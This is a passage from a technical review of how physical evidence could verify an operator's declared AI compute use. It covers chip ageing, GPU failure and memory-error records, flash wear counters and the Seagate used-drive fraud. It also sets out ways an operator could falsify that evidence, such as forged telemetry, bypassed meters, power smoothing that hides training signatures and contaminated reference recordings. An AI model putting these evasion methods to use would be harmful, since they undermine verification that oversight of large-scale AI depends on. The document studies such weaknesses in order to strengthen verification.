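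The study measured "use" as the time that users had booked, not the time that the boards spent computing. Some users presumably booked a board for a day and ran it for an hour, and Lanzieri and colleagues point out that this adds noise to the estimates. The difference between booked and working hours is central to a verifier's task, because hidden work may well run in hours logged as idle.

### Traces of particular work

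SRAM is unusual because its wear depends on the data it held. In principle, this could help identify which program a chip had run. Williams and colleagues got better results when they knew the program, because they could then predict which cells would change and in which direction.

Lanzieri and colleagues found a clear example in a separate set of seven microcontrollers from a particle accelerator in Germany, all of which had run the same program for two years. The program used only part of the memory, and the researchers could see where that part ended because its cells' start-up values were much more consistent from one start to the next. They saw no such boundary on the boards from the French testbed, where many users had run different programs.

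An AI chip is probably more like the testbed boards. The A100 has 40 megabytes of fast cache memory, but its contents change constantly as numbers pass through to the arithmetic circuits. If most cells spend about as much time storing ones as zeros, both sides of each cell wear equally and little trace remains. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they filled a memory with English text, whose bits are more evenly balanced than those of ordinary programs. Even after five simulated years, they could tell used chips from new ones only 64–70% of the time. Nobody has published such measurements for a chip that trained or ran an AI model.

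Because the trace left by ageing depends on the data a chip processed, it is also harder to estimate how many hours the chip ran. After five simulated years in both cases, Williams and colleagues correctly classified 95.3% of chips that had run a simple control program but only 79.1% of those that had run a signal filter. A chip with a faint trace may have run for a short time, or for years on data that had little lasting effect.

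### Failures in large clusters

The number of chips that break might show how hard a site has worked, even if wear on individual chips is hard to read. Hardware often fails during large AI jobs. Meta recorded hardware errors on 18 of 55 days while training its OPT-175B language model, according to Zhu and colleagues. *GPUAlert* (2026) cites a later study of about 150 million hours of A100 use at Meta, in which jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of about 7.9 hours before the first failure. If GPUs fail independently, that equals about one failure per GPU every 11 months.

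Many of these failures are unrelated to wear. In the ByteDance cluster, Sun and colleagues found that 46% of repair tickets concerned software, 13% the building or its environment, and 41% hardware. *Leto* (2026) reports that, across 19 large training jobs at the same company, engineers resolved 22.7% of failures by just restarting on the same hardware. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures.

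Hardware also fails for reasons other than use. Engineers often describe the failure rate over a product's life as a "bathtub" curve. The rate is high at first, as manufacturing defects show up, then low and roughly constant for years, and rises again when parts wear out. *AIReSim* (2026) attributes failures in the flat middle of the curve mostly to random events such as cosmic rays, temperature fluctuations and rare software errors. Such a failure gives no information about how many hours the chip had worked.

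AI chips in service seem to be in that middle part. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed errors on the Delta machine at the University of Illinois, using records that covered 895 days for 448 A100s and 146 days for 608 H100s, or 11.7 million GPU-hours. During early testing, a serious error occurred somewhere among the A100s every 0.15 hours on average. Once the machine was in regular service, the average time between errors lengthened to 1.4 hours and then showed no clear trend. The operators replaced only four A100s and two H100s. The records, which span about two and a half years, do not show wear making the chips less reliable.

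Older chips tracked for longer show a similar pattern. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. Of 19,319 GPUs, 1,127 had a lost connection to the rest of the computer as their first failure, and 3,093 had a memory error too large to correct. The other 78% had no recorded failure of either kind.

Memory errors are more common than broken chips, so Zhu and colleagues could look for a connection between these errors and workload. They examined 67.8 million GPU-hours on Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter. The 10,693 GPUs were A100s, except for 400 A40s on Delta. A double-bit error changes two bits in the same small block of memory, and the chip can detect the error but not correct it.

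| | Delta | Polaris | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 849 | 2,240 | 7,604 |
| GPU-hours (millions) | 7.32 | 14.66 | 45.79 |
| Double-bit errors | 9 | 39,837 | 17,926 |
| Separate events with such errors | 2 | 44 | 77 |
| Errors per million GPU-hours | 1.2 | 2,717 | 391 |
| Events per million GPU-hours | 0.27 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Polaris had over 2,000 times as many errors per GPU-hour as Delta. Most of this difference comes from bursts, in which one fault produces thousands of errors. Counting each burst as one event reduces the ratio to about 11, but even this figure is uncertain because Delta had only two events. A verifier who used the error rate from one of these machines to estimate the hours worked on another could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

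Within each machine, errors were only weakly correlated with how busy the GPUs were (0.20 on Delta and 0.18 on Polaris). Correlations with temperature and power ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 across the three machines. Errors also did not build up steadily in the most heavily used chips. On Delta, most affected GPUs had single-bit errors, which the chip corrects itself, for only one to three weeks, and the set of affected GPUs kept changing. Zhu and colleagues did not know which jobs had run, so they could not check whether particular kinds of work caused more errors. Average utilisation might hide such a link, but nothing in their data suggests a strong one.

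A few defective chips can account for most of the errors recorded. An earlier study of Delta that included its testing phase, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), counted 38,905 memory errors that the GPU had failed to contain. One GPU produced 99% of them. Leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error almost tripled the average time between errors on each server, from 67 to 190 hours.

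One type of error on Delta seemed to follow the workload. It occurs when a small control processor on the GPU stops responding, and the machine's staff noticed it was common during demanding machine-learning benchmarks. *Story of Two GPUs* reports 3,857 of these errors on the A100s and three on the H100s. The rate per GPU-hour fell by a factor of about 280. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to better driver software and partly to the way Nvidia combined the H100 with a central processor. Such a large difference between GPU models would hide any effect of the workload on the error rate.

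Counting errors on more chips would not solve the problem. On Delta, an A100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in 283,000 hours, or 32 years. At that rate, a site with 100,000 such chips would have about 400 errors in 47 days, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 5% if the errors were independent. But to convert that rate into hours of work, the verifier would have to know how many errors an hour of work causes at that site, and the comparison of the three supercomputers suggests that a figure from another site cannot be used.

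Sun and colleagues' attempt to predict failures supports the same conclusion. Their system used a GPU's recent power, temperature, utilisation and error readings to warn of four types of fault up to two days ahead. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.33 for an unexplained power fault to 0.71 for overheating, and only 22% of its warnings of the power fault were correct. This evidence is indirect because the system was tested on short-term warning signs, not years of wear. Still, if detailed readings of a chip's activity predict its failures this poorly, the failures alone are unlikely to show what the chip had been doing.

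Failure records could at least expose a carelessly forged log. At the rate reported for Meta's A100s, a job on 1,024 GPUs should fail about 90 times in a month. If an operator's log shows such a job running for a month without interruption, the operator has probably left something out. A plausible list of failures would prove much less, because the operator writes that list too, and the same chips would fail about as often while training a different model.

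## What wear in storage and memory records

An operator writes its own failure log, but a storage drive automatically counts how much data it receives. In a solid-state drive, which stores data in flash memory, each round of writing and erasing also slightly damages the memory cells. A verifier could compare an operator's declaration with both the drive's counters and the condition of its cells. This check is limited because AI chips can do a great deal of computing while writing very little to storage.

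### How flash memory wears out

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra conductor, the floating gate, sealed inside its insulation. The drive writes to the cell by applying a high voltage that forces electrons through a thin oxide layer onto the floating gate. The electrons stay there when the power is off and raise the voltage at which the transistor switches on, so the drive can later detect whether the cell has been written. The drive erases the cell by pulling the electrons back out through the same layer.

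Each program/erase cycle leaves defects in a flash cell's oxide, and eventually the cell leaks charge or makes too many errors for the drive to correct. Cells that store one bit typically last about 100,000 cycles, according to *Bit errors as a source of forensic information in NAND flash memory* (2017), while cells that store two or three bits last 5,000 or fewer.

A drive writes data in small pages but can erase only whole blocks of pages. In the chips that Buddhanoy and Ray (2024) tested for *Fortifying the NAND Flash Supply Chain with Innovative Security Primitives*, a page held 16 kilobytes and a block 2,304 pages, or about 37 megabytes. Before the drive's controller erases a block, it has to copy any data still in use to another block. The flash therefore receives more data than the computer sent. SNIA's *NVMe SAS SATA Endurance White Paper*, from a storage industry association, defines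 the ratio as

write amplification = data written to the flash ÷ data sent by the computer

The amount of data that a computer can write to a drive over its life is then

total data written = capacity × program/erase cycles ÷ write amplification

Micron, a memory manufacturer, describes a 512-gigabyte drive rated for at least 300 terabytes of writes, enough to fill it about 586 times. If we assume a write amplification of 3, each cell would have to survive about 1,760 write-and-erase cycles.

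Ratings vary greatly between drives. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #TBW* describes a one-terabyte Gigabyte drive, marketed for AI training, that is rated for 109,500 terabytes of writes, or 60 full writes a day for five years. Writing 300 terabytes would use up the whole rated life of Micron's drive but less than 0.3% of the Gigabyte drive's.

### The counters in a drive

Most drives keep usage records in a standard format called SMART. The records normally include how many hours the drive has been switched on. Solid-state drives often also record how much data the computer has written to them, and many report the manufacturer's estimate of how much of their rated life has been used, as a percentage that can go above 100.

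A drive's count of hours switched on includes idle hours. Its count of data written leaves out the controller's own copying, but the percentage of life used should reflect it. A drive that received many small, scattered writes may therefore show a lot of wear for little data. An inspector would be wrong to conclude from this alone that someone had altered the data count.

The controller also tries to spread erasures evenly over the drive. It keeps a cycle count for this purpose, as *MCFlash* (2026) explains. Spreading the wear makes a sample of blocks more representative of the whole drive, but it also means a block's wear gives little information about which files the drive stored or when.

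### Why much computing leaves little trace

Training runs write to storage mainly to save checkpoints, copies of the model from which the run can restart after a failure. Large runs need checkpoints because they can be interrupted often. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's 54-day training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used 16,384 H100s, and that uncorrectable memory errors alone interrupted it 72 times, or about every 18 hours.

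A rough calculation suggests that such a run might cause little wear. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, and each takes 14 bytes per parameter because it holds both the parameters and other values the training algorithm needs, then each checkpoint is about 5.7 terabytes and the run writes about 7,300 terabytes in total. These are illustrative assumptions, not Meta's figures. Spread over 1,000 drives of 8 terabytes each, that is slightly less than one full write per drive. If the drives could take 586 full writes, like Micron's, more than 21 million chip-hours of training would use up about 0.16% of their rated life. A wear counter that shows whole percentages might not change, although the count of data written would.

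The amount of data written also depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. Saving every ten minutes would write six times as much data as saving every hour, for the same computing. A developer can have honest reasons to save less often, because checkpointing takes time. Cui and colleagues cite studies in which saving, managing and restoring checkpoints added overhead of up to 40%. An operator might also save checkpoints to hard disks, which store data magnetically and have no flash cells to wear out.

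Preparing training data also involves writing to storage. Developers filter text, remove duplicates and convert the rest into tokens, often saving a new copy at each stage. At four bytes per token, a copy of 10 trillion tokens takes 40 terabytes, about as much as seven of the checkpoints in the example. Images and video take far more. But much of this work runs on ordinary processors, so a site could write a lot of data while its AI chips were almost idle.

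Inference writes the least data to storage. The chips read the model's parameters from storage, keep them in working memory, and produce answers that take up little space. A million pages of text at 3 kilobytes each take up only 3 gigabytes. Low storage wear is therefore not evidence that the chips were idle. Heavy writing at a site that had declared only inference would be worth asking about, though an ordinary database or a data-preparation job might explain it.

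Even then, the verifier might not be able to connect the data writes to particular chips. On Delta, the University of Illinois machine, the servers share a file system, so its drives would accumulate wear from all users' jobs.

### Working memory and its errors

An AI chip's working memory has no write limit comparable to that of flash. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, which a transistor fills or empties without forcing electrons through insulation. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second to and from its 80 gigabytes of memory. If it only wrote, it could overwrite the whole memory about 42 times a second. At that rate, flash cells with a life of 5,000 cycles would wear out in two minutes. The transistors in working memory still age, but there is no known way to tell from their wear how many times the chip has written to its memory.

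Working memory accumulates faults, and recent Nvidia chips keep a lasting record of some of them. According to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*, each section of memory has spare rows, and the chip can permanently replace a failing row with a spare up to 512 times. Cui and colleagues write that the chip replaces a row after one uncorrectable error or two correctable errors at the same address.

A retired row is evidence that the memory developed a fault, but the absence of retired rows shows almost nothing about how much a chip was used. Cui and colleagues counted 95 row replacements in 855 days among Delta's 848 A100s and A40s, so at least 753 of the GPUs (89%) had none. The A100s were busy about half the time, so a chip with no retired rows could be unused or could have done more than a year of work.

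Smaller errors are more common. *RangeGuard* cites a two-year study of 15,000 Huawei accelerators that found an average of 35 memory errors per device per month. But one permanent fault can cause many of these errors, and newer memory corrects many errors internally before any outside counter registers them. The logs that Cui and colleagues used left out corrected single-bit errors. A low count may therefore result from better error correction or less complete logging as easily as from less work.

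The error records also come through the chip's firmware and driver. Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics* specifies that the reported number of retired rows is the number of entries in a small memory on the card, not the number of rows replaced in the hardware. The two can differ without any tampering, since a replacement takes effect only after a reset. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* shows an H100 whose counter for corrected errors in its fast memory read 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold. Dell attributed this to a miscalculation and told customers to update the driver. That mistake is obvious, but a software error that produced a plausible number would be much harder to catch.

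A genuine repair can look like tampering. On its Hopper chips, which include the H100, Nvidia can permanently disable a faulty memory channel. This changes the physical measurements that attestation checks, and older drivers don't recognise the change, so attestation fails. A verifier would need the chip's repair history before treating such a failure as a sign of cheating.

### Measuring the cells instead of reading the counter

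An investigator can estimate the past use of flash from the cells themselves, without consulting the counter, which is not possible with retired rows. As with processors, most published methods are meant to catch dealers who sell used chips as new.

In *Non-Invasive Detection Method for Recycled Flash Memory Using Timing Characteristics* (2018), Sakib, Kumari and colleagues timed how long flash chips took to erase a block. A chip applies erase pulses of about a millisecond each and checks the cells after every pulse, stopping when all of them are clear. Defects in a worn block's oxide slow erasing, so the block needs extra pulses and its erase time rises in steps. New blocks of the same type take nearly the same time to erase, so an extra step is easy to spot.

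The team cycled 100 blocks per chip and looked for the point where the erase times of used and new blocks hardly overlapped. They accepted 98% confidence, meaning roughly that at most 2% of used blocks would still look new.

| Chip | Cycles before the test could detect use | Share of rated life |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, more than one bit per cell | 16 | 0.32% |
| Micron, one bit per cell, 25 nm | 67 | Less than 0.1% |
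| Toshiba, one bit per cell, 32 nm | 2,000 | 2% |
| Micron, one bit per cell, 34 nm | 2,700 | 2.7% |

This is impressive for a test that needs no measurement from when the chip was new. However, the threshold varies widely between types of chip and depends on temperature. The number of failed bits and the time to write a page also changed with use, but for both, the ranges for new and used blocks overlapped too much to tell them apart.

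Erase time is less useful for estimating how much use a chip has had. On newer flash with 64 layers of cells and three bits per cell, Buddhanoy and Ray found that erase time rose after about 50 cycles and then stayed the same until about 500, so they developed another test, which measures how well cells hold their charge. They cycled blocks up to 1,000 times, filled them with random data, and heated the chip to 120°C for five minutes, which they calculate is equivalent to about 42 days at room temperature. Then they counted how many bits had changed.

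Heating reveals differences that are hard to see just after writing. In a worn cell, some electrons lodge in defects in the oxide instead of on the floating gate. The cell looks normal at first, but those electrons escape quickly. The error rate after heating rose almost linearly with the number of cycles, up to 800, so an investigator who had already measured similar chips could use the rate to estimate a block's cycle count. In samples of 100 blocks for each level of use, the error rates of new blocks overlapped negligibly or not at all with those of blocks that had gone through more than 100 cycles. Buddhanoy and Ray call this 100% confidence. The error rates of the used groups overlapped slightly, so an estimate of the exact count would be less certain.

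If such a test showed that a drive's cells behaved as if they had been through 800 cycles while its counter reported ten, the counter would almost certainly be wrong. But in the earlier training example, each drive received less than one full write, or about three cycles if write amplification were 3. At that rate, reaching 100 cycles would take about 36 runs. The published tests are far better at revealing years of heavy writing than a single hidden training run.

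Access to the cells is another obstacle. Buddhanoy and Ray put bare memory chips in a socket, because a drive's controller normally corrects errors and hides them from the user. A verifier might have to take drives apart or get the raw readings from the controller, which would mean relying on firmware again. Their test and the one in *Exploiting Nanoelectronic Properties of Memory Chips for Prevention of IC-Counterfeiting* (2022) also erase whatever the tested block contained. The 2022 test itself adds about 100 program/erase cycles of wear, which is the least that Buddhanoy and Ray could reliably detect.

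Heat can also reverse some of the damage. StorageNewsletter's *R&D* (2025) reports other experiments by Buddhanoy, Ray and a colleague in which heat treatment restored about 30% of the endurance of 3D flash. Cells that had spent years in a warm data centre might therefore look less worn than cells cycled quickly in a laboratory. The published tests used blocks worn quickly by a known amount, and nobody seems to have tried them on drives from an AI data centre.

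Leftover data is sometimes better evidence than wear because it can show what a chip was used for, not just that it was used, but only if nobody erased it properly. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) examined 1,211 cheap USB drives sold as new and recovered meaningful old data from 76 of them, or 6%. They found no sign of recycled chips in 435 expensive drives.

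### The used Seagate drives

The German technology site Heise reported in *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* that a reader bought two 14-terabyte Seagate hard disks in January 2025 that a retailer had described as new. The casings were slightly damaged, but the SMART records looked normal. A few days later he checked FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics), a more detailed record that Seagate keeps on its server drives, and found that the disks had already run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. He ordered 16-terabyte replacements from another dealer, and their FARM records showed 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that someone could reset the SMART values and thought the FARM hours were probably correct.

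Other buyers then checked their own drives, and almost 200 readers had found the same problem by the time Heise published *Hard disk fraud*. Their drives had run for an average of about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous use. Heise later raised the count to more than 250 readers, with reports from several European countries, the United States and Australia. It suspected that many of the drives came from Chinese operators of Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for providing disk space. Chia's network had shrunk by about 15 exabytes since the summer of 2024, roughly the capacity of a million 16-terabyte drives.

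At this stage, keeping two records seemed to have worked, because the fraudsters had reset the one that buyers normally checked and left the other alone. Heise's *Ironwolf also affected* reports that as the fraud spread to more models, some sellers also changed serial numbers, but the FARM record still showed the real hours.

Heise's *Even more sophisticated* later reported that fraudsters had managed to alter the operating hours in the FARM record too, at first on 20-terabyte drives, so that the two records agreed but were both false. Seagate explained that FARM collects its figures from several internal logs, which someone with enough knowledge could clear. A more detailed figure, the hours recorded for each of the heads that read and write the disks, still revealed the fraud. But it was easy to misread, because a popular checking program mistakenly showed the heads' running time in seconds.

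In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided a workshop outside Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 Seagate drives. Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* reports that they also found Western Digital and Toshiba drives, which are harder to identify as used because they have no equivalent of FARM. The article says FARM records cannot be erased, which contradicts Heise's earlier reporting and Seagate's explanation. The claim seems to have been true only in the sense that the fraudsters had not yet managed to erase those records.

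SMART and FARM were separate records on the same drive, so anyone who had the drive could try to change both. FARM was useful at first because the fraudsters had overlooked it or did not yet know how to alter it. A verifier who compared two counters on an operator's drives would be in the same position as those early buyers, with no way to know when the operator had learned to alter both. The number of cases that buyers found also doesn't show how often the check failed, because a drive with two matching false records would have passed as new.

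More independent evidence came from outside the drives. Seagate's warranty records showed that the first reader's disks had been sold as parts for other companies' systems, and Seagate told another buyer that his drive had originally gone to a Chinese company. The fraudsters could not change those records by altering a disk. The Malaysian investigation began when a local sales manager noticed large drives being sold online at unusually low prices. Seagate bought one, confirmed it was counterfeit and informed the authorities.

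## How physical evidence could be falsified and what guards against it

The resellers who disguised used Seagate drives changed the stored numbers but not the worn parts. An operator could similarly try to change the figures its AI chips report. It could also interfere with a meter, change the power draw being measured, corrupt the reference that the verifier compares the measurements with, or alter the wear on the hardware. These methods require different kinds of access, and researchers have tested some of the defences much more than others.

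| Point of attack | What public sources warn of | Access it takes | Main published safeguard | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported reading | Forged or replayed telemetry, reset counters | Control of the monitoring software, the firmware or the drive | A second record that somebody else keeps | On one desktop computer, and by accident in the Seagate case |
| Sensor | Opened meters, hidden cables, unmetered generators | Physical access to the building | Verifier-owned meters, tamper-evident packaging, cameras | Nuclear inspectors use similar measures; no published trial at an AI site |
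| Physical signal | Hidden work that resembles declared work | Ordinary control of the jobs | Detectors tested on disguised work, extra measurements | On small numbers of chips and in simulation |
| Reference | Contaminated recordings, compromised reference chips | Control of the chip during recording, or help from a manufacturer | Witnessed recordings, known test workloads | On one chip |
| Wear | Ageing that someone has sped up or partly reversed | Possession of the hardware | Comparison with other evidence | Only proposed for AI chips |

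### False reports and reset counters

An operator that controls the software or firmware between a sensor and the verifier could send invented readings or replay real ones recorded during permitted work. A company that rents its chips from a cloud provider usually lacks that control.

The counters inside a chip are not much safer. Ansari compares three designs for counting operations on the chip and considers the cheapest the weakest against a determined opponent. It reuses counters that chips already have, which firmware can reach and which were meant for debugging. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. This would be easier to protect, but the whole system would depend on one processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design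 and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Other schemes give the chip a task and judge it by its answer. Kimpson and colleagues object that these tests run on the operator's untrusted hardware. They also cite work showing that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass a cryptographic proof meant to show that a real model produced an output.

Comparing the report with a record that somebody else keeps seems more promising. The smart plug in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment was a simple example, though it could have exposed only a crude forgery. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection, according to Ansari, so a customer would need the provider's help to falsify those records. They don't cover chips that a company owns, and no single provider sees all the work of a customer that uses several.

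### Tampering with meters and wiring

Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings, both in their limits on hidden work and in their detection rates for whole buildings. In their data centre simulations, the verifier installs and owns the meter, and the operator controls everything behind it, including the equipment that delivers power to the chips.

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier might make that assumption true. Tamper-evident packaging is much easier to make than tamper-proof packaging, because it only has to show that someone got in, not keep them out. Cameras could watch for attempts to open or bypass a meter. Readings would have to be frequent, and perhaps at random times, so that an operator could not simply slow its chips before each one.

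Even an intact meter gives a false total if electricity reaches the chips by another route. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors would also compare the meter readings with the site's cooling and electrical equipment and with the heat the site gives off. That comparison could reveal a large bypass but probably not a small one, because cooling equipment is only a rough indicator of how much computing a site does.

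More detailed measurement means more equipment to guard against tampering. Measuring every chip separately might mean redesigning servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply.

The operator has reason to distrust the meters too, since one could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose letting the operator check a random sample of the meters, and having inspectors read the meters' logs on site while the operator watches. Both practices come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

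Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. But nobody appears to have published a trial in which a skilled team tried to defeat the meters, seals and cameras at an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten still consider a system built on such measures technically sufficient, mainly because inspectors could shut a site down if everything else failed.

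### Work shaped to resemble declared work

An operator can also falsify the evidence by changing what the chips do, without tampering with any instrument. This needs no special access because the operator already runs the chips, and no seal or camera would reveal it.

Baker and colleagues call the result a spoofed physical signature. In their example, the declared job takes fewer chip-hours than its readings suggest. They recommend looking for extra measurements or restrictions that would prevent this.

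Later experiments have tested related threats. Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity from an energy reading, and several teams have measured how often disguised training escapes a detector. These experiments involved hiding extra energy use or the type of work. Nobody seems to have published a test of the original concern, a compressed job that keeps its signature.

The same paper describes how an operator could hide work even when the verifier has correctly calculated what each reading could mean. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but claim 100 of A and 100 of B and produce results for those. It would then have accounted for only 200 of its 400 operations. Baker and colleagues would rule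 out the false claim by requiring explanations in which the servers were used efficiently, but they acknowledge that an honest operator may sacrifice efficiency to answer its customers faster.

### Power smoothing in honest data centres

Operators who are hiding nothing still have good reasons to flatten their power use. A training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while the chips calculate and 7 MW while they exchange results (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, *EasyRider*, 2026). The draw switches between these levels faster than generators can adjust.

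Repeated swings are also dangerous if they match a natural frequency of the grid, because each push then adds to the last. In 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations of about 200 MW that stopped only when the plant was taken out of service. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, uses this case to explain the risk from AI training. The team found that the swings in a large training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to natural frequencies of turbine shafts and long transmission lines. Kimpson and colleagues' detector for whole buildings searches within that range, so equipment that protects the grid from these swings also suppresses the signal the verifier is looking for.

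There are several ways to smooth the load, and they affect different measurements:

| Method | How it works | Where it could weaken the power pattern | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | The chip does extra calculations when the main job pauses | On the chip's power cable and everywhere beyond it | Rises |
| Power floor | The chip's controller keeps its draw above a set minimum | On the chip's power cable and everywhere beyond it | Rises |
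| Storage in the rack | Capacitors or batteries charge during pauses and discharge during heavy work | At the building's meter and on the grid, but not on the chip's cable | Nearly unchanged |
| A battery for the whole site | The battery does the same where the site connects to the grid | On the grid, but not inside the building | Nearly unchanged |

The last two columns follow from where each method acts, and nobody has confirmed them with a working detector.

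Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a system that adds filler work and slowed the main job by less than 5%. They note that such a system may need adjusting when the main job changes, to keep that job's power pattern "well hidden". They wanted to protect the grid, but a dishonest operator would also want to hide the pattern. The filler can be artificial calculation or a useful job of lower priority, so a verifier could not assume that it produced nothing, and an honest operator would have to declare it.

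Power floors also increase energy use, by 10.5% in a simulation based on a real training job with the floor set at 90% of the chip's rated power. For an A100 drawing 300 W, the same increase would add about 32 W, which is most of the existing 41.2 W uncertainty in its overhead. The floor doesn't remove power swings completely. Power in the GB200 systems that Choukse and colleagues describe can still vary by at least 20% of rated power.

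Storage wastes much less energy, and NVIDIA now builds it into its racks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that hold 65 joules for each GPU. In a test during language model training, they largely eliminated variations in incoming power and lowered its peak by 30%. The Vera Rubin racks, which NVIDIA planned to ship in the second half of 2026, hold 400 joules per GPU. At 1,000 W, 65 joules last 65 milliseconds and 400 joules last 0.4 seconds, as long as many of the pauses in Kimpson and colleagues' simulated training.

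Batteries can smooth slower changes in power draw. Jensen and colleagues' prototype for a 10 kW rack combines batteries with a filter for faster changes, and spreads sudden drops in power over 30 seconds or more. Upstream equipment registers only a slowly changing load, and the training software doesn't need to be changed.

None of these studies tested whether a detector could still recognise training. The closest evidence comes from Kimpson and colleagues, who modelled partial smoothing as filters between the chips and the meter. They also simulated an operator that raises power during the pauses, much as filler work does, and this did not defeat their detector. But they write that an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely "would erase any passive signature", and they did not model one. Nobody has published a test on recordings from a rack with smoothing equipment, so the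 detection rates for whole buildings may be too optimistic for the newest hardware.

A flat power trace is therefore weak evidence of concealment, even at a site that has declared only inference. NVIDIA says that training and inference both cause large power swings, and its racks include energy storage whichever the customer plans to run. A flat trace might be more suspicious at an inference-only site if, as Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says, training causes repeated power swings across a facility and inference does not cause similar ones.

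The operator also controls some of the smoothing. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* says an administrator can switch the GPU feature on or off and adjust it on Blackwell and newer chips. A power signature recorded with smoothing off might not match the same job run with smoothing on, so an innocent change of setting could set off a false alarm.

It is uncertain how much operators will use the built-in feature. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says that the feature lasts only one or two years, depending on use, and describes a software alternative that the company tested on real training jobs. Choukse and colleagues call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. They also mention that GB200 systems have a counter for how much of that lifespan has been used. An inspector might use the counter as a rough record of past smoothing,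 though this figure too would come from the operator's own hardware.

Banning power smoothing is hardly practical, because utilities may limit how fast a customer's load can change and penalise those who exceed the limit. A verifier could get around energy storage by measuring power between the storage and the chips, but this would require more sensors and access to the racks. Measuring at a different point doesn't help against filler work or a power floor, because both change how much power the chip itself draws.

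### Spoiled references

Even accurate meter readings are misleading if the verifier compares them with the wrong reference. In Kimpson's test of a signature check, including a minute and a half of training in the reference recordings was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden run. An operator that controlled what the chip ran during the recording could do this without touching the verifier's equipment.

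Kimpson tried the known training safeguard on one chip but only proposed the witnessed recordings. He did not test whether inspectors could notice an operator interfering, which is the harder part.

For whole buildings, Kimpson and colleagues also mention that the verifier could set its alarm threshold using artificial traces generated from the recording it is checking. It would then need no period known to be free of training. In their own experiments, they set the threshold with simulated honest traces instead, so how well this option would work is unknown.

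Re-execution instead relies on the verifier's own chips as a reference. Baker and colleagues warn that these chips could contain a hidden modification, though adding one would probably require a manufacturer's cooperation. They suggest taking sample chips apart layer by layer and scanning them, but Cankaya noted that some sabotage is nearly invisible even under an electron microscope. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that rival states would both trust "a tall order". An operator might also submit code and data designed to mislead the re-execution, and Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for this among the unsolved problems.

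### Altered wear

Published experiments show that people can speed up the ageing of chips and flash memory and can partly reverse it. Heavy or light wear therefore doesn't prove how much the hardware was used. Heat, voltage and long idle periods have similar effects in normal service, so unexpected wear doesn't prove tampering either.

Evidence from wear would be more convincing if it agreed with evidence from outside the hardware. For example, a manufacturer's shipping records can show that a chip shipped too recently to have run for as many hours as its wear suggests. Seagate's warranty records were useful in this way, but nobody has tried such a comparison to check how AI chips were used.

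### Secrets and false accusations

Sensors that are harder to fool tend to reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which researchers worked out an AI model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions or memory traffic. A probe on every chip might therefore expose commercial or military secrets that a single meter for the building would not. Baker and colleagues propose that sensitive analysis be done on small computer clusters that both sides can guard, and that verification cover only large-scale computing. They also worry that whoever runs the system could abuse it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any penalty.

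Honest operators will sometimes fail a check. For example, an operator might run scientific simulations on its AI chips, which would match no declared AI job. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move this work to ordinary processors, let the verifier confirm from the code that it is not AI, or reveal it if it isn't sensitive. These options would resolve many disputes, but each would require the operator to give up some speed, privacy or convenience.

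Evidence of tampering is also ambiguous. A broken seal doesn't show that hidden work took place, and a careless technician could have broken it. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so the verifier would not have to prove what the operator was hiding. If the same rule covered damaged seals, it would need to allow for accidents.

Comparing several channels can reduce false accusations, but it can also let more cheating go undetected. Suppose two checks each flag an honest site on 1% of days and a cheating site on 90%. If their errors are independent, accusing an operator only when both checks flag the site reduces false accusations to one day in 10,000 and detection to 81%. Accusing the operator when either check flags the site raises detection to 99% and false accusations to about 2%.

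The errors may not be independent. Two power meters behind the same smoothing equipment could miss the same training run, and one change in an honest workload could cause false alarms from both. A meter and an employee are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. Baker and colleagues note that employees could report attempts to get around other safeguards. To protect informants, they suggest that operators regularly send many employees to an office that the verifier guards, so a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

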